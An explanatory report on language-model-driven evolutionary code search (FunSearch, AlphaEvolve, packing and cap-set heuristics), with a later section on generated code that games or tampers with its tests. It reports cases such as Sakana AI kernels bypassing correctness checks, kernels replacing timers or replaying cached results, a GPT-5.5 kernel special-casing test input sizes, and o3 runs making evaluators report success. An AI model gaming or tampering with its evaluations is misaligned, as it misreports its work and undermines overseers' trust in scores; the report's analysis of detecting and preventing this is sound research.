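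### A complete packing method

Quan, Sun and López-Ibáñez (2025), in *Re-evaluating LLM-based Heuristic Search*, gave a model much more of the program to write. The task was to pack boxes of various sizes into as few containers as possible. A single function had to choose the next box and its container, position and orientation, while the fixed code only repeated this step until it had packed every box. The search used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Evolution of Heuristics, a method similar to FunSearch that stores a plain-language description with each program.

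Only 2 of the first 20 programs worked. Nine crashed, two ran out of time, and seven produced invalid packings, such as ones with overlapping boxes. The function itself had to enforce the rules, unlike the one in FunSearch's bin-packing program.

The researchers then added tested code for checking overlaps and other constraints, and let the model repair programs after seeing their errors:

| Stage | Working programs | Timeouts | Other errors |
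|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| With checking code | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| After three rounds of repair | 17 | 3 | 0 |

The checking code moved part of the job back into human-written code. It sharply reduced errors, but many of the new programs were too slow until the model repaired them.

Even with these supports, the search refined almost nothing except the rules for scoring boxes and positions. It started from programs that packed the largest box first and never found a different overall strategy, such as building the load in walls. Quan and colleagues suggest that earlier research may have concentrated on scoring functions because of a limitation of language models, rather than because they are the best part to evolve.

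Their experiment is too narrow to establish this, as they partly acknowledge. They used one model on one problem, and each search had only ten rounds with a population of five. AlphaEvolve used the same model together with a stronger one from the same generation and made extensive changes outside the loss function. The starting program, the feedback and the size of the search may therefore matter as much as any general preference for scoring functions.

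### How much the fixed code contributes

Quan and colleagues also moved their best scoring function into a stronger program written by people. That program makes many packings with some random variation, then uses an exact solver to select the combination of filled containers that needs the fewest in total. The table gives the number of containers used across all 47 test problems, with averages over three runs for the stronger program:

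| Scoring rule | Simple greedy program | Stronger human-written program |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved | 763 | 694.3 |
| Hand-designed | 762 | 699.7 |
| Random choice | not reported | 714.0 |

The smallest possible number of containers is 689. The stronger program with random choices needed 49 fewer containers than the greedy program with the evolved function, so most of the improvement came from the fixed code. Replacing the random choices with the evolved function saved about 20 more containers, with 401 packings per problem compared with 10,000 for the random version.

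The advantage was smaller under realistic rules. When each box needed full support from below and some types of boxes had to travel separately, the evolved function in the stronger program used 746 containers, while the exact method used 720. Quan and colleagues suggest that the evolved function's success depended heavily on the stronger program, which people had designed for the problem without these rules.

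*Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) compares heuristics, or scoring functions, for *hierarchical planning*, in which a planner breaks a large task into smaller ones. The rest of the planner's code stays the same. Within 10,000 steps of search, the planner solved 116 problems with model-written heuristics, and 83 and 86 with two established ones. When it solved a problem with both kinds, the plans were usually the same length, and in all but two domains they matched on every such problem. Here, the evolved part mainly affected how much searching the planner had to do.

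### When a narrow scope helps the search

A narrow scope works best when people already know how to build valid solutions and only the order of choices is hard to find. In the first 3D packing programs, by contrast, the fixed code didn't keep the results valid.

A restriction also helps when it removes most candidates but keeps some of the best ones, as symmetry did for admissible sets. Novikov and colleagues suggest that short functions for building a solution work well when good solutions are highly symmetric, but that it is better to evolve the search method itself when they are irregular. This hypothesis fits the difficulty of describing an irregular cap set with a short priority function.

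A narrow scope hurts when the main weakness is in the fixed code. A better scoring function could not turn the greedy packing program into one that compares many packings, and a better loss function could not give AlphaEvolve's matrix program a new optimizer. People can then let the model change more of the program or improve the skeleton themselves. Quan and colleagues' second experiment suggests that improving the skeleton can work very well if a strong method already exists. If none exists, a wider scope may be the only way to find one, though it will probably need more checking code and better models.

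### Why these experiments don't measure side effects

All of these experiments measured search performance by set size, number of containers used, number of problems solved or similar scores. Code can have side effects without changing its score, so even a large difference in score between the narrow and wide versions doesn't show how often the generated code did something besides its task.

Quan and colleagues came closest, because they sorted failed programs into crashes, invalid packings and timeouts. But these categories describe failures to produce a usable result. A working program that also saved data or contacted another computer would still have counted as valid.

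Most of the comparisons didn't vary the relevant permissions either. FunSearch's scoring function, its list-writing function and its function for symmetric sets were all Python code. The random-mutation version was the exception because its list of operations included no way to open files or use the network. That restriction could have reduced side effects, but the researchers reported only the sizes of the sets it found.

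A direct test would keep the model and task the same and vary how much of the program can evolve, such as a function that returns one score, a function that returns an ordered list, and a whole file. It would run each program in a sandbox that records every attempt to open a file, use the network or change the skeleton's data, including attempts the sandbox blocks. Researchers would also have to count programs that the search discards, because those have already run before the evaluator rejects them. This matters especially for X-evolve, where a single model call can lead to hundreds of program runs.

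## What published evolved functions contain

The supplement by Romera-Paredes and colleagues contains fifteen functions that FunSearch evolved. In the table, "in a list" means that the function's only loop builds a list in a single line, and the last column names any library the function calls. The nodes of a cycle graph form a ring, and the corners problem is about avoiding three points arranged in an L shape.

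| Function | Loop | Inner function | Library calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap set, 9 dimensions | no | no | NumPy |
| Admissible set I(12,7) | yes | no | none |
| I(12,7), more readable version | yes | no | none |
| Admissible set I(15,10) | yes | no | none |
| Partial admissible set, 21 entries | yes | no | none |
| Partial admissible set, 24 entries | yes | no | none |
| Packing, best OR-Library rule | in a list | yes | NumPy |
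| Packing, short OR-Library rule | no | no | NumPy |
| Packing, Weibull rule | no | no | none |
| Cycle graph, 7 nodes | yes | no | none |
| Cycle graph, 9 nodes | yes | no | none |
| Cycle graph, 11 nodes | in a list | no | NumPy, itertools |
| Corners, set of 137 | yes | no | none |
| Corners, set of 53 | yes | yes | NumPy, itertools |
| Corners, set of 370 | yes | no | none |

None of the fifteen functions draws random numbers, keeps data between calls, opens a file or uses the network. None imports anything, contains an open-ended `while` loop, calls itself or changes the data it receives. All are pure as printed, so guarantees that depend on purity apply to them. They also finish on the inputs the researchers used, although the 9-node function reads the third entry of its input and would crash on an input with fewer than three entries.

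### Wasted work in the 11-node function

The function for the 11-node graph, which found the 754-point set, uses more of what Python allows than most do, but largely for unnecessary work. Its input is four numbers from 0 to 10. It replaces every 9 or 10 in the input with 8 and builds a list of 81 sequences, each with four numbers from 1 to 3. It doubles each number in a sequence, then adds 1 and the input number in the same position. It multiplies the four results by 1331, 121, 11 and 1 and adds them up. It then divides each of the 81 totals by 9 and returns the sum of the remainders.

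Because 1331, 121 and 11 leave remainders of 8, 4 and 2 when divided by 9, the input matters only through one number. If the input is *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* after the replacement, that number is the remainder of 8*a* + 4*b* + 2*c* + *d* when divided by 9. Working through the nine possible remainders gives only five different scores:

| Remainder | Score |
|---|---|
| 8 | 342 |
| 0 or 6 | 333 |
| 1, 4 or 7 | 324 |
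| 2 or 5 | 315 |
| 3 | 306 |

A lookup table with nine entries would therefore produce the same 754-point set, but the function builds its 81 sequences for each of the 14,641 possible inputs, about 1.2 million in total. FunSearch favors short code, but not fast code, as long as a function stays within the time limit. The extra work is harmless here, but it shows that code with no effect on the score can survive selection.

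Zhai and colleagues matched the 754 points with a function that contains a few lines of arithmetic. It also multiplies the first three entries by 8, 4 and 2, but doesn't build the list of sequences.

### What mathematicians learned from the code

The function behind the 512-vector cap set relies heavily on three comparisons. It checks whether the second entry of a vector equals the last, whether the third equals the second-last, and whether the fourth equals the third-last. Romera-Paredes and colleagues called each match a reflection.

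The order in which the skeleton added the vectors was another clue. The first 128 contain no zeros, the next 256 have four nonzero entries, and the last 128 have five. Of the 256 eight-dimensional vectors without zeros, the cap set contains exactly the 128 that have at least two reflections. After finding similar conditions for the other vectors, the researchers could write down the whole set directly, without a priority function or greedy search.

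For the admissible set I(12,7), researchers also used FunSearch to make a successful function easier to read. They subtracted a millionth of a point from the function's score for each vector outside the set that it ranked above some vector inside. There are only 531,441 vectors, so the total penalty was always less than one point, and dropping a vector from the set to reduce the penalty could never raise the score. The new function was longer, but it showed more clearly that the code treats the 12 positions as four groups of three, which led to the symmetric skeleton.

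Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, considers this interaction between the program and the mathematicians the most interesting aspect of FunSearch. He notes that it depended on readable code and could not have happened with an opaque system. He gives nearly all the credit for the insight to the mathematician who examined the function.

### A short packing rule, line by line

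The short packing rule for the OR-Library problems has three lines. In plain notation, it does the following for every bin with room for the item:

```
penalty = 1.56 × free space − item size − 4 × ln(free space) + 0.16
if penalty > item size, change penalty to 0.56 × item size
score = −penalty
```

The first line gives a bin a higher penalty the more free space it has. On its own, this would rank bins in the same order as best fit. The second line departs from best fit by lowering the penalty of all bins with a lot of space to the same moderate value. The third line turns low penalties into high scores.

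Suppose an item of size 40 arrives and three bins have room for it:

| Free space | Gap after placing the item | Penalty after line 1 | Penalty after line 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| 55 | 15 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| 150 (empty bin) | 110 | 174.1 | 22.4 |

Best fit and the evolved rule both choose the bin with 45 units free. Without that bin, best fit would choose the one with 55, leaving a gap of 15, while the evolved rule would open the empty bin. No later item could fill that gap, because items in these problems have sizes from 20 to 100.

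The same calculation for other item sizes shows which gaps the rule avoids:

| Item size | Uses the tightest bin if the gap is at most | Avoids gaps of | Treats all larger gaps equally from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 9–14 | 15 |
| 40 | 9 | 10–21 | 22 |
| 100 | 11 | 12–40 | 41 |

The rule is only roughly right. For an item of size 20, it accepts gaps of 15 to 19, even though no later item can fill them. For an item of size 100, it avoids gaps of 20 to 40, even though they could hold another item. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that it performs slightly worse than their best rule but significantly better than best fit.

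### Simpler versions of the evolved rules

The best OR-Library rule contains an inner function with eleven steps that scores each bin by the gap the item would leave. Gaps of up to 2 score 4, and the score falls to 1 for gaps of 6 or 7. Gaps of 8 to 21 score between 0.9 and 0.98, and larger gaps score 0.99.

Six of the eleven steps never affect a placement. An empty bin has 150 units of space and no item is larger than 100, so an empty bin always scores 0.99. A bin where the item would leave a gap of 8 to 21 scores less than that, so the rule never chooses one.

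Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, reduce this rule to three cases. It uses best fit when the gap left in a bin would be at most 7, avoids gaps above 7 and up to 21, and uses first fit for larger gaps. The original rule differs slightly from this summary because it scores gaps of 0, 1 and 2 equally, so it may choose a bin with a gap of 1 or 2 over a perfect fit.

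Herrmann and Pallez found that FunSearch's rule for Weibull-distributed items behaves approximately like this:

1. If the item fits a bin exactly, put it there.
2. Otherwise, use the open bin with the most space, as long as more than 21 units remain free afterward.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

Herrmann and Pallez also examined a rule from Evolution of Heuristics, and proposed a family of packing rules with two thresholds. These rules put an item in a bin where it would leave a gap smaller than the lower threshold. If there is no such bin, they choose one where the gap would be larger than the upper threshold, and if that isn't possible either, they open a new bin. Herrmann and Pallez ask whether two loops that try different thresholds could replace the evolutionary search. For bins of capacity 150, there are only about 11,000 pairs of whole-number thresholds, far fewer than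 the million or so programs in a typical FunSearch run. But they identified the family by studying evolved rules, so the comparison leaves out the work of finding it.

### Packing items from other distributions

The evolved packing rules work well on longer sequences than those used to train them. FunSearch trained its OR-Library rule on sequences of 120 items. On sequences of 1,000, the rule used 2.47% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 4.94% for best fit. The search also gave consistent results for Weibull-distributed items. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran it ten times, and on sequences of 10,000 items the resulting rules used an average of 0.44% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 3.90% for best fit. But the item sizes in these tests came from the same distribution as the training data.

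The best OR-Library rule can waste space when items come in other sizes. Suppose 180 items of size 10 arrive, and each bin again has a capacity of 150. Best fit puts 15 items in each bin and uses 12 bins. The OR-Library rule stops after 12 items per bin, because a 13th would leave a gap of 20, which it avoids. It therefore uses 15 bins, 25% more than best fit. A gap of 20 is nearly useless when the smallest item has size 20, but here it could hold two more items.

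Herrmann and Pallez adapted the rules by changing their thresholds. For sizes spread evenly over a range, they set the lower threshold to a third of the smallest size and the upper one to the smallest size plus 1. For the Weibull rule, 8.4% of the original items were smaller than 20, so they chose the threshold that 8.4% of items in the new distribution would fall below. They tested the adapted rules on various distributions and concluded that the evolved rules can be generalized. Their conclusion applies to the underlying strategy, since people had to simplify the code and adjust its thresholds first.

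How well a rule handles new item sizes doesn't depend on whether it has side effects. The OR-Library rule is pure and makes only valid placements, but it wastes three bins in the example. A look-ahead rule, by contrast, could do well on every distribution.

### Functions from later searches

X-evolve's published functions also consist largely of arithmetic, comparisons and loops. One that builds a 512-vector cap set contains several methods for choosing which entries to compare. A setting at the top of the function selects one, so the others never run. The unused methods are probably left over from options the search tried.

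X-evolve's packing rule for Weibull-distributed items uses only arithmetic and standard NumPy functions. It gives a bonus to bins with between 0.9 and 1.0 units free, which Zhai and colleagues say helps the rule fill bins completely. But their test items have whole-number sizes and their bins have a capacity of 100, so if the skeleton passes the free space in those units, no bin can qualify for the bonus. The rule would still reward perfect fits through another term, so its good results do not confirm that the bonus helps.

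Vicenzi and colleagues describe their evolved function for the weak Schur problem as read-only. It chooses where to put a number *k* based on how far each class extends, its size and spread, which of its members are close to *k* or half of *k*, and which members add up to *k*. Running the saved function again produced the same partition, which is some evidence that the function doesn't depend on random numbers.

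Vicenzi and colleagues did not test what each of these signals contributes. They also did not fully preserve the model version, random seed and search settings, so others can check the function but cannot repeat the search that found it.

### Why published functions are limited evidence

None of the fifteen published FunSearch functions has side effects, but this doesn't show how common side effects were during the search. The fifteen are a small selection of the most successful programs, and even in a random sample of that size, finding none would be consistent with a rate of up to about 18% at the usual 95% confidence level. The best run for I(15,10) needed 1,732,100 calls to the language model, according to figures Davis obtained from the researchers, and the supplement prints one function for that problem. Davis also points out that the researchers don't say whether they tried FunSearch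 on problems they left out of the article.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues lightly edited the functions before publication, renaming some variables, adding comments and removing unused lines. Removing lines could hide side effects. For example, a line that saves a file doesn't affect the returned score, so an editor could reasonably consider it unused. Nothing indicates that this happened, but only the unedited code could rule it out.

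The language model also had little opportunity to target the rest of the program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed the functions that came before `priority` from the prompt, so the model saw neither `solve` nor `evaluate`. To change the score directly, it would have had to guess the names and workings of code it couldn't see. The starting function includes a description that mentions the cap set, so Davis slightly overstates the case in saying that the model never learned what problem it was working on.

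Codey was also much weaker than current models, and the researchers chose a fast model over a better but slower one. The functions it wrote are therefore poor evidence of what a stronger model would write, especially since stronger models have sometimes gamed their tests.

Later publications add limited evidence. By July 2025, Herrmann and Pallez had counted 485 papers citing the FunSearch article. About ten of these proposed a new packing rule evolved with a language model and compared it with FunSearch, and only five of those ten or so printed their best rule.

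Researchers publish rejected programs even less often, though these would be more likely to show crashes, endless loops or blocked attempts to use the network. Some searches do keep them. For example, Surina and colleagues trained the model on pairs of failed and working programs so that it would prefer the working ones. This teaches the model to avoid code that fails, but not necessarily code with side effects, because a program that works and also writes a file can still be the preferred example.

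## Generated functions that gamed or altered their tests

A search that selects functions by score can select ones that score well without doing their task. A generated function can do this by gaming its tests or by altering them, and only altering them involves the program around it.

In *score gaming*, the function keeps to its interface, but its return values score too high because the score measures the task badly. In *tampering*, the function affects the test program itself, for instance by changing its timer, taking its reference answer or altering its stored data. For example, if a packing search always tests on the same sequence of items, a rule that only returns numbers can get an excellent score by following a lookup table for that sequence. A rule that tampers could get an equally good score by resetting the skeleton's record of free space so that no bin ever filled up.

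A generated function that alters its tests breaches the limit a fixed skeleton is supposed to set, but one that only games them does not. A pure function can't alter its tests, though it can exploit a loosely defined score as well as any other function can.

### Sakana AI's kernel search

Most of the documented cases involve *GPU kernels*, small programs that run one calculation on a graphics processor. The model typically fills in one function, and a fixed test program calls it on sample inputs, compares its output with that of a trusted version, and times it. Faster kernels score higher as long as their outputs match. As in FunSearch, people write the program around the function. But a kernel's score depends on its measured run time and a sample of inputs, whereas anyone can check a finished FunSearch cap set later.

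In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search. It translated code written with PyTorch, a neural network library, into kernels that were supposedly 10 to 100 times faster. The website Hackster reported in an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) that outside testers could not confirm these speedups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user found the problem after examining some of the kernels.

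Sakana then acknowledged, in a statement reprinted in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in "a number of cases". This was tampering, because the kernels passed for a reason unrelated to their answers. The company mentioned other exploits but described them too briefly to classify. It strengthened the evaluation and timing code against many of the loopholes, apologized and began revising its paper.

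The statement does not include how often the exploit occurred, but evolutionary search could easily have spread it. A kernel that avoids the check can skip the calculation and finish almost immediately, and its high score makes it a likely starting point for later kernels. The models used were not especially strong by 2026 standards. Import AI lists DeepSeek V2 and R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several of OpenAI's early reasoning models.

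### Counts from a 2026 kernel benchmark

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) provides the kind of count that Sakana's statement lacks. In this benchmark, *agents* (models that can use tools and work through many steps) wrote the kernels. Automatic checks led to the rejection of 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total. The four most common types were:

| What the kernel did | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
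|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precise numbers than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced timing functions so that they reported short times | 134 | 3.3% |
| Did part of its work where the timer did not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored a result during the correctness check and returned it during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

Using less precise numbers is score gaming, because the output stays within the test's tolerance. Replacing the timing functions is clearly tampering. The other two types are harder to classify because neither changes the test program's code. Hiding work from the timer makes the measured time wrong, and replaying a result requires memory that lasts between calls. A pure function could do neither, because it has no side effects and stores no state. If no submission falls under two types, about 7.4% of all submissions relied on side effects or stored state, including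 the 3.3% that replaced timing functions.

These figures count cases caught by a combination of tests during the run and a language model's analysis of the code, so they may include some false alarms and omit exploits that both methods missed.

Two later benchmarks built defenses into the test program. *CANN Bench* (2026), for kernels that run on Ascend AI processors, protects the timing code and rejects any run whose timing can no longer be trusted. It also accepts a result only if the output is real data with the expected structure. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts each kernel into a complete system for running language models and measures how quickly the whole system responds, which makes the score harder to game. It runs the timing and accuracy checks in separate processes, where the kernel cannot tamper with them.

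### KernelBench-Verified

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the FunSearch arrangement. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the 250 problems of KernelBench, an existing benchmark. Each model answered in a single turn, without tools or feedback, and a fixed test program judged the result. They took five answers per problem and kept the fastest correct one.

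The clearest exploit was a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The standard test used only random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was always the same as the input. The kernel returned any input of the test's size unchanged, which made it 374 times as fast as PyTorch, and computed ReLU only for inputs of other sizes.

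This form of score gaming needs no side effects because the decision depends only on the size of the input, which the function receives as an argument. Zhang and colleagues consider the exploit deliberate because the size condition matches the test exactly. The model could write that condition because its prompt contained the code that generated the test inputs.

The researchers added hidden tests that kept each input's size but tripled its values, multiplied them by 0.01 or reversed their signs. Reversing the signs caught the most failures, including the ReLU kernel's. Tests that varied only the size would have missed that failure because the kernel worked correctly at other sizes.

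GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 under the standard test to 0.88 under the stricter one, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of this drop came from a difference in settings rather than from exploits. The original benchmark ran PyTorch without a fast mode that modern graphics processors support, so a kernel could look fast just by using that mode. The hidden tests had the largest effect on the 100 single-operation problems, where they lowered GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.37 to 1.17.

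On 35 of the 250 problems, or 14%, at least one model's kernel passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. This is not a rate of gaming, because it counts a problem even if only one of the seven models failed, and it includes ordinary errors. For example, one GPT-5.5 kernel used a formula that was accurate for small inputs but lost precision when the values tripled. Zhang and colleagues write that leading models "frequently" engage in reward hacking, but these numbers are not enough to confirm or refute that.

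The researchers also examined the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after both corrections. Two language models both flagged six of them, and the researchers judged four, under 1% of the total, to be genuine exploits. However, the hidden tests had already removed the more obvious cases. The judges were looking for shortcuts tied to the test inputs, so the audit does not measure tampering.

To deal with the four exploits, Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and their sizes from the prompt and had the models write new kernels. None of the earlier exploits still worked. FunSearch had a similar protection, because its prompts left out `solve` and `evaluate`. But hiding the tests may help less in a long search. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told which hidden tests it failed could adjust its code to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. An evolutionary search gives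 similar but weaker feedback, since each score carries some information about the test.

### METR's rates for o3

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports much higher rates. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems on long technical tasks, ran an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as an agent on RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks, and HCAST, a larger and more varied collection.

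| Task | Runs with reward hacking | METR's example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize a kernel | 6 of 24 | changing the timer or copying the test's answer |
| Build a system that solves programming-contest problems | 12 of 28 | making the evaluator always report success, or looking for leaked solutions |
| Speed up a script (LLM Foundry) | 21 of 21 | computing the answer in advance and storing it |
| All of RE-Bench | 39 of 128 | |
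| All of HCAST | 8 of 1,087 | |

The 100% rate comes from a task where the typical exploit was a stored answer, which does not require changing the scoring code. The examples from the first two tasks mostly involve tampering. But METR also counted runs in which o3 looked for leaked solutions that did not exist, so not all of these 18 runs affected the test program.

METR's staff inspected unusually high scores on RE-Bench, then read every run of the three tasks where they had found exploits. HCAST scores can't exceed 1, so exploits don't stand out as unusually high scores, and METR instead had another model flag suspicious runs for people to review. When METR compared the two methods on an older model, they found five cases in total. Checking high scores found three of them and the flagging model found four, so METR's totals may be well below the true number.

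Instructions made little difference. METR added various sentences to the LLM Foundry prompt and ran each version 20 times. The model planned to reward hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, and in the same share when the prompt included "Please do not cheat." When asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended, it planned to reward hack in 95% of runs. With 20 runs each, these percentages are too imprecise to rank the prompts, but reward hacking plans remained common with every instruction. METR excludes successful exploits it finds from its reported results. It suggests that developers who detect an exploit in training should repair the scoring code instead of penalizing the model, since penalties may teach it to hide exploits better.

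These agents could do more than the model in FunSearch, which only completes a function. Yet one of METR's kernel examples is a function that takes an input and returns a result. When the test program called it, the function found the answer that the test program had already calculated, returned that answer, and interfered with the timing. It didn't use the agent's tools while it ran. It succeeded because it ran in the same program as the test, and FunSearch's evolved functions also share an interpreter with the code that scores them.

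FunSearch's model also could not read the scoring code. METR found reward hacking more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, and suggests this may be because the agent could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. Harder tasks or differences in the software around the model could also explain the gap. If visibility is the main cause, hiding the skeleton from the prompt helps prevent reward hacking. It would help less when the skeleton is public, as FunSearch's is, because a later model may have been trained on it.

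The rate of reward hacking also depends on whether an honest solution can pass the tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, includes nine with ambiguous instructions. For some of these, a program could hardly pass without storing the expected answers or changing the tests. Reward hacking was much more common on the nine ambiguous problems than on the others.

### Loopholes in mathematical scores

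Scoring can be exploited in pure mathematics too, where results don't depend on timing. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the verification code instead of genuine solutions.

One of the problems concerns large networks in which edges join some pairs of points. The edge density is the chance that an edge joins two randomly chosen points, and the triangle density is the chance that three randomly chosen points are all joined to each other. The task is to find the smallest possible triangle density for each edge density. Mathematicians already know the answer, which forms a curve.

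AlphaEvolve had to write a function that returned 100 lists of numbers, each describing a network. The evaluator calculated two densities for each network and plotted them as a point. It then joined neighboring points with straight lines and gave better scores for smaller areas under those lines. The search soon reached a smaller area than the one under the true curve, which no correct solution can do.

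The straight lines caused the error because the true curve bulges upward between certain points, so a line joining two of those points runs below it. At an edge density of 1/2, a network need not contain any triangles, and at 2/3 the smallest possible triangle density is 2/9. Halfway between these edge densities, the line gives a triangle density of 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119. The evolved function had selected networks that made the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

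The researchers replaced the straight lines with an upper bound that holds whatever networks the function returns. From each point they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line with a slope of 3 to the right. The true curve never rises above any of these lines, so the area under all of them can't be smaller than the true area. With this score, the search converged on the correct answer.

This was purely score gaming, because the function returned real networks and didn't tamper with the evaluator. The researchers had told AlphaEvolve only to find 100 lists of numbers, not what problem they were for. Leaving `solve` and `evaluate` out of a prompt therefore doesn't prevent score gaming, since selection by score can find a loophole even if the prompt contains no information about it.

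The researchers noticed the loophole because they knew the right answer. On an unsolved problem, an impossible score could look like a new record, so the score has to be sound from the start. Georgiev and colleagues took precautions on several other problems:

- For a problem about cylinders that touch each other, they required every contact to lie inside a fixed box. Otherwise, nearly parallel cylinders could have exploited rounding errors.
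- For a problem about sets of whole numbers up to *N*, the score was the size of the set divided by *N*, minus 1 for every pair that broke the rule. The first part can't exceed 1, so any positive score meant a valid set.
- For a problem about where certain functions change sign, they compared a fast checker that used rounded decimals with a slower one that used exact fractions. They describe the fast one as "leaky".

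### Where an exact check is enough

Cap set searches are much less vulnerable to gaming and tampering. The score is the size of the set, which is exactly what mathematicians want to know, so there is no gap between the score and the goal for a function to exploit. A separate check of the saved set would expose any tampering that raised the score during the search.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) argues that once the fixed code around an evolved function is correct, people can leave the function free to use anything from a hard-coded pattern to a random search. In its introductory example, AlphaEvolve evolves a single function that proposes the centers of circles. Fixed code rejects malformed proposals and calculates the radius itself.

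A separate check of the finished object can expose a false record, as long as the function can't reach the checker. But until someone runs that check, a function that reported one could still become an example for later prompts during the search and crowd out functions that reported accurate results. The check also can't undo anything the function did to the computer.

The argument doesn't extend to kernels, because a kernel has to be right on every possible input and the tests cover only a few. Someone also has to measure its speed again on a trustworthy clock. Bin packing falls in between, because a separate program can confirm that a packing is valid and count the bins, but the packing doesn't show whether the rule read later items in advance.

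Even an exact check helps only if the problem is well chosen. In three KernelBench problems, the required calculation always gives 0, so a kernel that just returns zeros is correct on every input and could appear 30 to 200 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues removed the three problems because no test of the output could reject such a kernel.

### How far "AI Finds A Way" applies

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that AI systems tend to find ways around the limits people set for them. It supports this with 26 accounts representing the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen of the accounts are new and come directly from the scientists involved. The collection separates systems that satisfied a badly chosen objective from systems that broke the intended constraints of their environment, which is close to the distinction between score gaming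 and tampering.

The accounts are good evidence that generated code both games and alters its tests in many kinds of system. They can't show how often this happens, because Dharna and colleagues chose cases that were surprising. Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behavior commonplace, but their collection has no count of the runs where nothing unexpected happened.

Many of the accounts also involve systems that can do far more than a priority function can, such as programs that play video games and robots that handle objects. These systems take a long series of actions, each of which changes what they can do next. A pure cap set function could at worst produce a small cap set.

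The claim does apply to how these systems select behavior. The collection is a sequel to an earlier one about evolutionary algorithms, which also keep whatever scores well. If an evolved Python function can reach an exploit, the score can favor it, just as it can in a robot. For FunSearch, the danger therefore depends more on what the interpreter and sandbox allow the function to do than on the small size of the interface.

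But selection favors an exploit only if it raises the score, and side effects such as copying a file don't. The kernel cases and the accounts in *AI Finds A Way* are therefore much stronger evidence about tampering with tests than about side effects in general.

Dharna and colleagues argue that the same tendency can produce scientific discoveries when researchers combine it with well-defined objectives, rigorous verification and human judgment, so they do not conclude that people should avoid such searches. FunSearch's cap sets are a good example of a discovery made this way.

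### No strict test of a single function

None of these 2026 measurements uses a strict single-function setup, in which a model writes only the body of one function without seeing the rest of the program, and a skeleton builds the result from the function's return values. KernelBench-Verified comes closest because its models had no tools and answered in one turn. But they saw the test inputs, wrote the whole calculation instead of a scoring rule, and were not part of a long search. SOL-ExecBench counted tampering, but in code written by agents.

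It is therefore unknown how often priority functions evolved with 2026 models tamper with their tests. The 14.5% from SOL-ExecBench and the 30% from RE-Bench are poor substitutes, because both include score gaming and come from agents whose tasks rewarded speed or other measurements that are easy to distort. A priority function for cap sets offers fewer opportunities to tamper, and the model writing it is shown less of the test. But FunSearch ran about a million functions per search. If only one in 100,000 tampered successfully, a search that size would still include about ten, and their scores would put them among the first functions the search reused.

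## How far the effects reach once the function is in use

A pure function in a perfect sandbox can still have large effects, because the surrounding program acts on the number it returns. In the cap set search, the number only affects the order of the vectors, and mathematicians can check and use the resulting list without running the function again. Other programs run the function every day, or use its numbers to train a robot or a language model.

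### Ranking machines in Google's data centers

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processors are idle, or the reverse, which leaves *stranded* resources that no further job can use. Novikov and colleagues treated the problem as bin packing in which every item has two sizes, processor capacity (CPU) and memory. An early version of AlphaEvolve started from Borg's existing scoring rule and evolved a replacement.

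The new function receives four numbers, which are the CPU and memory that the job requests and the CPU and memory free on one machine:

```
c = CPU requested / CPU free
m = memory requested / memory free
score = -(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

Borg excludes machines that are unavailable or too small for the job before the function scores the rest. It then assigns the job to the machine with the highest score, although it also weighs other objectives. Because the function scores only machines that can take the job, Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction". FunSearch's packing program gives the same guarantee.

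Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes (GB) of memory:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score | Free afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cores, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 36 cores, 144 GB |
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| 4 cores, 16 GB | 1 | 1 | −4.0 | nothing |
| 40 cores, 32 GB | 0.1 | 0.5 | −5.8 | 36 cores, 16 GB |

The last machine scores worst because the job would take half of its memory but only a tenth of its CPU. A second such job would use up the memory and strand 32 cores. Among the balanced machines, the rule scores the emptiest one above the perfect fit, which is the opposite of best fit. In ordinary bin packing this would use more bins than necessary, but Google already has the machines and wants to leave each one with a usable mix of resources.

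The researchers scored candidates in a simulator, using historical snapshots of jobs and capacity across Google's data centers. They then tested the chosen rule on recent data that the search had not used, found that it beat the existing rule, and deployed it across all the data centers. Measurements after deployment matched the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

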